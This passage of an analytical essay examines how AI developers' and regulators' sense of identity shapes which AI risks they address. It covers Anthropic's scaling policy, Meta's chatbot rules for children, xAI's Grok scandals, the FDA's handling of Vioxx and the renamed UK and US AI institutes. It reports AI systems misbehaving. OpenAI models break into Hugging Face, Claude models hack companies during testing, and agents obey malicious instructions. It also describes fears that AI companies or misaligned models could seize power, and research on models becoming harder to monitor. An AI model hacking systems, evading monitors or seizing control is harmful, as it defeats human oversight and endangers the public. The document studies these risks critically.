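| Anthropic | "Responsible development" of AI for humanity's long-term benefit | A careful developer at the frontier speeds up the race, or seizes power itself |
| Google DeepMind | "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", above all through science | Its models manipulate ordinary people who use Google's products |
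| Meta | "Build the future of human connection" | Artificial companions harm the people who talk to them |
| xAI | "Understand the universe", with a "truth-seeking" model | A model with few restraints spreads lies and abuse |

The last column was inferred from the companies' missions after most of the events were known, so a match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been. If a company readily admits the danger in its row, that counts against the explanation.

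### Anthropic and the race

Anthropic says it builds a technology it considers dangerous partly because it believes others will build it anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds that how dangerous AI is depends on how developers build it, and that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. Rivals can copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and they compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, then almost always become much more interested in the practice, a process he calls a "race to the top".

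Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months.

But a successful company also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. If Anthropic's example cut that to 15%, but the competition it created added 5 percentage points, the chance would be 20% again. Both effects are very hard to measure, so people who agree on the known facts about Anthropic can still disagree about whether it should exist. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

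### The promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to promise that the company would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by keeping this promise. The company dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the think tank GovAI, the new version did not lower any safeguard already in use.

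Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It won't commit to following the second list if other developers don't. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It accepts that this has not happened yet.

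People involved in rewriting Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave somewhat different reasons for the change. The employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for it for about a year and thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. This is a serious problem for the race to the top, because companies that copy Anthropic's commitments can also follow it in weakening them.

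The identity explanation would predict this revision. People who believe the world is safer with their company at the frontier will see leaving the frontier as a danger in itself, so a rule that might force them to leave starts to look reckless. A financial explanation predicts the same revision, because a company that paused would lose customers to competitors.

The timing also raises doubts about the motive for the change. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) explained in its public log that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". This was a fair reason to redesign the rule, since a threshold that can't be measured reliably is a poor trigger for a pause, but a company that simply didn't want to pause would also have redesigned the rule at about this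 point.

Anthropic's record is mixed on Barkett and colleagues' test of whether revisions follow safety evidence or competitors' moves. In May 2025, the company amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it launched the first model to which it applied that standard. Version 3.0 of the policy cites competition. But Anthropic made the policy stricter in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

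The company also took on new duties in place of the old promise. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead, but if the company's justification rests mainly on those rivals, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

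### Asking everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of equally misaligned models could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

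His plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself and has since begun working with such evaluators.

Four days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it more cautious, left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that important staff members who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. If an organization had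 punished staff for this warning, only those who were leaving would have given it.

The resignation probably didn't cause Amodei's change of mind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made a similar call in June. In July, Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for a slower pace.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that holds every company in its current position benefits the leader. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His proposal could be both sincere and self-serving, and readers can't tell from its wording how much it is of each.

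Anthropic's next step was more expensive. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic gives up sales by doing this, whether or not other companies follow. But pausing releases doesn't by itself limit how a company uses its models internally, and internal use is how AI speeds up AI research.

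By then Anthropic was facing an organized attack on its identity. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) dates to 18 November, just before the company sold shares to the public, accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Its signatories include Nate Soares, who wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster. They disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, so such a broad coalition is better evidence of distrust than of any particular mistake. The charge that the company "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained, but fairer to the footnote of May 2025.

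Amodei has acknowledged the warning that Anthropic contributes to the AI race, and the company has given something up to act on it. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and all his remedies assume that Anthropic should stay at the frontier. Premise 3, the claim that organizations discount warnings that contradict their identity, applies here, if at all, to the narrower warning that Anthropic should not be at the frontier.

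### Could Anthropic seize power?

Anthropic's leaders have imagined their company as a tyrant in some detail, though a company that sees itself as unusually responsible should find this even harder to do. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. AI companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

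Claude's constitution lists a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the outcomes Anthropic would consider most catastrophic. It tells Claude to refuse to help with such an attempt, even if Anthropic asks. It also acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

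These passages count against premise 3, because the company voluntarily disclosed a danger that contradicts its view of itself about as sharply as any could. The company is also much blunter about this danger here than in its stock-market filing.

Anthropic has written more about this danger than it has done about it. A model's refusal offers limited protection against the people who train it, because they could train a new version that doesn't refuse. The Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies have controls that would stop even their chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all important development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. This could reveal a plot,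 but someone would still need the authority to stop it.

### Google DeepMind and manipulation

Google DeepMind is best known for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of the company's researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Scientists can easily picture a terrorist misusing biology, but they might be slower to worry about a chatbot that talks people into things, especially when their employer earns most of its money from advertising.

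In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. It said it would handle the problem through its rules for models and users, and that many of the dangers of AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework.

The two companies had similar products, staff and legal duties, which makes them useful to compare. OpenAI said it would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not explain how the risks it left out failed these criteria. The last criterion makes persuasion hard to include, since people usually change their minds gradually and can change them back. It also excludes most emotional dependence. Such a criterion can exclude a whole class of harm without anyone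 having to argue that the harm is unimportant.

Google DeepMind said that its addition of manipulation built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Its identity as a research laboratory may have helped, because it already treated manipulation as a scientific question and had methods for studying it. But its expertise in the subject explains the decision equally well. Google DeepMind also made its decision after the industry had seen from OpenAI's sycophantic update what a flattering chatbot could do, whereas OpenAI had revised its framework just before that update.

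The new rule covers less than its name suggests. It concerns models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. It therefore still mainly covers harm by outsiders with bad intentions. The definition is a poor fit for the case of a lonely man whose chatbot keeps him talking because the company trained it to hold his attention.

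Google's conduct has also fallen short of its promises. In March 2025 it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but took weeks to publish the model's safety report. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them.

### Meta: openness and companions

Meta's identity has at least two parts, and each makes the company likely to overlook different risks. For years its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented Meta as the champion of open AI, and the company released models that anyone could download and change. In 2024 he argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can inspect it. But nobody can recall a downloaded model if it turns out to help criminals.

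Meta's 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest mark of the twelve companies for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. Meta commits in the framework to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only when a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Once another company's model can do the same damage, Meta may release its own. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to make open.

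The other part of Meta's identity is connecting people, and the prediction is more accurate here. In 2025 Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants many more, and suggested that AI could help fill the gap. Someone who sees artificial friends as a treatment for loneliness will be slow to recognize that they could do harm.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that defined for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. It allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages on children erroneous, and removed them after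 Reuters asked about them.

OpenAI missed its dependent users partly because nobody was measuring them. At Meta, people from several professions considered how a chatbot should talk to a child, then wrote and approved rules for it, so they must have had the chance to notice the danger. Perhaps each profession looked only for its own kind of problem. A lawyer could ask whether a sentence was illegal and an engineer whether a rule was clear enough to apply, and neither would have to ask whether a 14-year-old should have a flirtatious chatbot.

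Profit is a strong rival to identity as an explanation. People who talk to a chatbot for longer see more of Meta's products, and Reuters reported that Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. But a company interested only in profit might have foreseen the damage the document would do once it became public.

Meta changed course within weeks and began training its chatbots not to discuss romance, suicide or self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls.

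### xAI: truth and restraint

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build an AI that would seek the truth rather than repeat what he saw as polite falsehoods. On this view, a safety filter is a danger because it teaches a model to lie. The company would probably find it hard to accept that its chatbot, Grok, needs more restraint.

In May 2025, xAI's Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", days after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The company apologized, deleted the instruction and explained what had gone wrong. xAI could treat both episodes as technical faults, and because Grok's claims were false, correcting them was consistent with the company's stated aim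 of seeking the truth.

xAI responded more slowly to the next scandal. Around the end of 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. xAI first limited the feature to paying customers. By the time it stopped Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes, several governments were threatening action or had already blocked Grok.

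Hostility to censorship can explain this, but a commitment to truth can't, since a fake nude misrepresents the person in it. Musk's reply fits premise 3 better than anything Anthropic or Google DeepMind did, because he answered a warning about harm by questioning the motives of the people who gave it. But hostility to censorship may be only Musk's opinion rather than xAI's shared identity, and a company in which one man has so much power could behave this way whatever its staff believed.

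Truth-seeking seems to have influenced how xAI measures danger. In its August 2025 framework, the company tests for loss of control partly with a benchmark that records how often a model lies under pressure. A model passes if it lies less than half the time, which is a strangely low standard for a company devoted to truth. Honesty is relevant to control because people can't supervise a model that deceives them, but an honest model could still refuse to switch itself off.

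### Which dangers the frameworks cover

The table sorts what each framework covers into the five kinds of AI risk. The Anthropic column describes the July 2026 version of its framework. The other columns describe the 2025 versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, and those companies may have added risks since.

| Kind of risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Chemical and biological weapons | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Weapons, cyberattacks |
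| Loss of control | Sabotage by misaligned models; automated AI research | Automated AI research; early work on misaligned models | No | Yes, but no limit on acceptable harm |
| Accidents in use | No | No | No | No |
| Harm to users | No | Only large-scale manipulation | No | No |
| Concentration of power | Partly, mostly as advice to the industry | No | No | No |

The four companies' missions differ more than the dangers their rules cover. A company that wants to connect people and one that wants to understand the universe both cover weapons and cyberattacks, and neither sets a threshold for harm its chatbot does to teenagers. This similarity is easier to explain by the frameworks' shared origin than by the companies' differing identities. All four companies wrote their frameworks after making similar promises about severe risks, and they read each other's drafts and hire each other's staff.

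The empty rows also have an innocent explanation, because the frameworks are meant for catastrophes. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No single user's crisis could meet either threshold. Companies address smaller harms in other documents. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), for instance, clarifies the requirements for using Claude in health and finance and combines the rules against fake accounts and propaganda. But a usage policy mainly sets rules for customers, so it is better suited to addressing misuse than faults in the product.

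Some of the differences seem to come from what companies will accept as evidence. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, left out the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considered research on the subject immature. Google DeepMind had the same thin evidence but still covered misaligned models, though it called its thresholds exploratory and attached no limit on acceptable risk to them.

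### Low marks for risk culture

In the scores Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025, Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) were far ahead of Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (16%). All the scores were low, even though a company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on each of the 65 criteria. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before February 2026, which still included the promise to pause.

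Risk culture, meaning how much awareness of danger is part of people's daily work, was among the most neglected subjects. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for safety drills and for interviewing its engineers about early signs of trouble. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for regular information security training and xAI partly for writing that it might survey its employees about future developments.

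A document can reveal little about a company's culture. TEPCO's staff recited safety principles every morning and would have scored well. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% and Google DeepMind 10% on whether leaders express a commitment to managing risk, and within months xAI's chatbot, Grok, was altering images of strangers to undress them. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, looked at companies' research and model reports as well as their frameworks, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues gave the two nearly equal scores because Meta's written commitments were more explicit.

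The marks for speaking up are more informative, since they concern rights that employees could use. Anthropic scored 90%. It lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and doesn't use contracts to stop former employees from criticizing it over safety. Coxon's colleagues publicly endorsed his warning while they still worked there, which suggests that the promise has some effect in practice.

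### What company researchers publish

Research papers also indicate a company's priorities, because they take months of skilled work. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178, or about one in eight, were on safety and reliability. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

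The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, invented facts, copyright, and features that make a product persuasive or addictive.

This matches the empty rows in the table and what happened at OpenAI, which released its sycophantic update a month after the count ended. Professional identity is a plausible cause, since alignment researchers choose problems their field respects, and many of them would see a study of addicted users as outside their field.

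Lawyers may influence what companies publish as much as researchers do. A published paper showing that a chatbot is addictive could become evidence in a lawsuit, whereas a paper on deceptive future models creates no legal risk today. Companies also study their users without publishing the results, and in 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The count therefore covers only what companies were willing to publish, and they may have known more. University researchers can't easily fill the gap, because they rarely get data on how people use commercial models.

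### Rules and conduct

A company may be more careful than its published rules require, or it may not follow them. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the frameworks at face value, accept that nobody outside can tell which without an independent audit. As an example of a company not following its rules, they cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month after the model came out, dropped the thresholds.

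In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the danger minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Without this admission, outsiders would probably never have learned that the tests were late, so a company with a clean record may just have disclosed fewer of its lapses.

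A company may follow every rule and still test its models under different conditions from those in which it uses them. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan of GovAI argues that companies often run their newest models internally without the safeguards that protect the public, so published tests may not represent how staff use them. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring it applies to public versions.

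The rules that matter most to users may not be public. In the summer of 2025, anyone could read in Meta's framework what the company would do about a model that helped to make a biological weapon. Its rules on what its chatbots could say to a child were in a different document, which Meta had not meant outsiders to see.

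## How regulators' idea of their job affects the risks they pursue

Meta and xAI wrote their own safety frameworks, so they could leave out any dangers they chose. Government agencies have less freedom, because they must follow laws and ministers' instructions. But laws rarely settle which dangers an agency should investigate first, how many people should work on each, or whose opinion counts when staff disagree. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has the best-known theory of how agencies make those choices: he thinks they protect the reputation they already have.

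### Reputation as a source of power

*Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010) traces how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, became so powerful. For Carpenter, an agency's reputation is what its audiences believe about its abilities and duties. The FDA's audiences include Congress, drug companies, doctors, scientists and patients. They judge whether it gets results, is technically competent, cares about the people it should protect, and follows proper procedure. The FDA can rarely satisfy everyone at once. For example, approving drugs faster pleases patients waiting for a treatment but may worry scientists.

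Reputation in this sense is close to image, so it can influence how officials see their own agency. Even an official who doesn't share the agency's idea of itself has a reason to protect its reputation.

Carpenter argues that a reputation for competence and vigilance helped the FDA control a powerful industry and resist attempts to weaken the agency. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he says the public believes the agency has kept people safe. Many scholars expect little of regulators. *Regulating by Repute*, a law review essay on Carpenter's book, mentions the fear of capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that regulates it.

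The FDA's idea of its job dates largely from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. She became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. From then on, the FDA was known above all for stopping bad drugs before they reached a pharmacy.

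In a 2013 study, Moshe Maor and colleagues tested the theory on Israel's banking regulator by examining how it responded to criticism in the press. The regulator tended to stay silent about work for which it already had a strong reputation, and to answer criticism of core work for which its reputation was weaker or still forming. This is good evidence that agencies manage their reputations, but the study covers what the regulator said, and an agency could talk about one danger while working on another.

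*Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises Carpenter's history but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. Carpenter's theory can fit opposite outcomes, a weakness it shares with the identity explanation of the Port Authority. An agency known for catching bad drugs has a reason to act quickly against one it approved by mistake, but it also has a reason not to admit the mistake.

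### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. The next year, Merck reported a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, in which 0.4% of those who took Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those who took an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, but without a placebo group the trial couldn't show whether this was true. The FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to agree on a label that described the result. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug, which about 20 million Americans had taken.

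In November 2004, senators questioned David Graham, the associate director for science and medicine in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety. He had studied the medical records of 1.4 million patients and estimated that Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. He testified that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about high doses. FDA managers disputed his account and his estimate.

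It was the second such dispute that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* notes that a House subcommittee had already held hearings on antidepressants for children. Andrew Mosholder, who worked in the same office as Graham, had found that the drugs were associated with suicidal behaviour in young people. The FDA kept him from presenting this conclusion to its outside advisers in February 2004 and commissioned another analysis. It reached the same conclusion, and in October the agency ordered its strongest warning for the drugs.

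The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, to examine the whole drug safety system, and the institute's committee reported in 2006. The introduction to its report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), explains that the committee did not judge how the FDA had handled Vioxx or any other single drug. For the chapter on the agency's organization, *A Culture of Safety* (2007), committee members and staff spoke in confidence with more than 30 current FDA employees.

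The committee found that the FDA office that approved new drugs also led most decisions about those drugs afterwards. The safety office had an advisory role, and its only formal power was to excuse companies from certain reporting requirements. Even after Vioxx, it had just 132 full-time posts for monitoring drugs on the market, up from 94 in 2004. The FDA had reorganized this work four times in ten years, and the committee suspected that the changes were mostly cosmetic. Senior managers seemed to regard the tension between the two offices as a minor distraction. The committee concluded that the drug centre urgently needed to change its culture, and it recommended giving the safety staff a formal share of authority over drugs already on sale.

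Professional training contributed to the tension. Most reviewers in the approval office were physicians who had learned to analyse randomized trials. They often considered the safety office's case reports and patient records "soft" evidence, while that office's epidemiologists found them informative. The physicians had a point, since people who take a drug may differ from people who don't in ways that records miss. But the first warning about Vioxx came from a randomized trial, so distrust of soft evidence can't explain why the new label took two years.

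Money and law explain much of why the FDA focused more on reviewing new drugs than on monitoring those already on sale. From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees in return for faster reviews, and by 2005 the fees covered about half of the drug centre's work. The FDA had to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and tell Congress whether it had done so. It had no such target for finding harm later. Until 2002 the law barred it from spending any fee money on monitoring drugs already on sale, and after that it could spend only about 5%. It also could not order a company to change a label, so it had to negotiate or threaten to take the drug off the market. In 2007 Congress gave it the power to order new warnings and studies.

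It is unclear whether faster reviews let through more dangerous drugs. The committee cites figures showing that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety rose from 1.56% in 1993–96 to 5.34% in 1997–2000. But only 15 drugs were withdrawn between 1985 and 2000, so a few could account for the rise.

The safety office had so little say because FDA managers made its staff consultants to the people whose decisions they were checking. No statute required this, and giving the office a vote would have cost no money. This is fairly strong evidence for premise 2, that identity affects which warnings get attention and resources, because an agency that took pride in judging new drugs gave its authority to the people who judged them. It is also some evidence that the agency discounted warnings that its own judgments had been wrong. However, approval staff told the committee that they had too little time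 to examine safety after approval as thoroughly as they wanted, so some warnings may have been neglected because of overwork rather than identity.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. Neither was a regulator. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the British institute would test advanced models but take no responsibility for decisions to release them. It could therefore measure a risk but had no power to stop a company. It would study misuse, weak safeguards, loss of control and harm to society, which included bias, manipulation and psychological effects on users.

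In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and have a new team for criminal misuse. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

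Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that it was unclear whether anyone would now deal with the harms the agency had dropped (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were working on bias, and that future risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

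The American institute changed more. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's original job as defining AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess rival countries' AI, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

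The US center for AI safety got its third name in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its test reports. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the center to mute its findings, while others think it could bring more influence and money.

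| | UK institute, before | UK institute, after | US institute, before | US institute, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Security and crime, with bias left out | Defining and reducing AI risks | "Demonstrable risks", rivals' AI, foreign regulation |
| Staff | 23 technical researchers in early 2024, and a research director for societal impacts | More than 100 technical staff and a criminal misuse team | A small team whose head of AI safety was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano | No permanent director; $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK budget |
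| Published work | Tests of weapons and cyber skills, safeguards and autonomous behaviour; some examples of bias | The same subjects without bias, plus large studies of persuasion and monitoring | Joint tests with the UK of Anthropic and OpenAI models | Tests of Chinese models in 2025; no new public test reports by November 2026 |

The American centre's work followed its new instructions closely. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The centre also counted how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims. Work on chemistry has continued through a partner, Scale AI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports.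 In October 2026 the company released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

The American centre may have left loss of control off its list of "demonstrable" risks in 2025 because the best evidence for it came from laboratory tests. That has not been a good reason to exclude it since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Ignoring the danger now would suggest that the centre's priorities depend on something besides the evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether the centre is still ignoring it because it isn't publishing its tests.

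### Did the new name change British research?

The British institute has funded and published work on models that misbehave by themselves, although a body that thinks of itself as a security agency might be expected to neglect them and study criminals and spies. The first grants it offered under its new name, worth up to £200,000 each, covered oversight and control of AI systems as well as misuse, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

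*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) followed this up with results from the institute's tests of unreleased models. A system is monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. Companies now often have one language model monitor another's actions, its written reasoning, or both. If a model plans a theft in its written reasoning, the monitor can stop it before the first step, but otherwise the monitor has to recognize the theft from the actions alone. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

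*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, states that "Alignment is not solved". In a post about the paper, the institute calls this subject a research priority. It also lists an incident during its own testing among the recent cases of AI systems misbehaving, although it had a reason to keep quiet about that because its reputation depends on careful testing.

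Monitoring AI agents fits easily within a security agency's role. Banks and armies have watched their networks for intruders for decades, and an AI agent that breaks its instructions looks a lot like a dishonest employee. The alignment fund is harder to explain this way, because alignment research is much further from ordinary security work. The institute's staff are a more likely reason for both the monitoring and the fund than its name. Many of them had worked on AI safety before they joined, and they kept their professional identity when the institute was renamed.

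Some of the work on society's problems also survived. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists "human influence" among the main subjects of the AI Security Institute's first two years of testing. The institute's researchers ran experiments on political persuasion with almost 77,000 people. They also ran a survey in which a third of British respondents reported using AI for emotional support in the past year. In June 2026 the institute published a test of whether chatbots identify themselves as AI when people ask.

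The factsheet's list does not include bias. So a minister's explicit instruction about one subject did change the research, while the new name seems to have done little by itself. Comparison with the American centre supports this. Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, but one grew and kept publishing while the other lost its leaders and went quiet.

### What other governments chose

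Other authorities started from different work and had different laws.

| Authority | Its usual work | AI risks it has pursued | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Office | None before 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Companies that sign the code must assess it |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Unfair and deceptive business practices | False claims about AI, chatbots' effects on children | Not part of its chatbot inquiry |
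| Cyberspace Administration of China | Online content | Banned political content, discrimination, emotional dependence | In guidance, without a required test |

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office turned this definition into a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Their final version, from July 2025, names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies must also look for other risks, but the code doesn't specify them.

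Early drafts had a fifth risk, large-scale discrimination. The experts moved it to an optional list in March 2025, a month after Kyle removed bias from the British institute's remit. Also in March, Wired reported that the American institute had deleted "AI fairness" from its agreements with outside researchers. Three bodies with quite different ideas of their jobs set aside the same risk within weeks, so a shared political mood is a more likely explanation than identity. Europe also had a legal reason, since other parts of the AI Act already deal with discrimination in areas such as hiring and credit.

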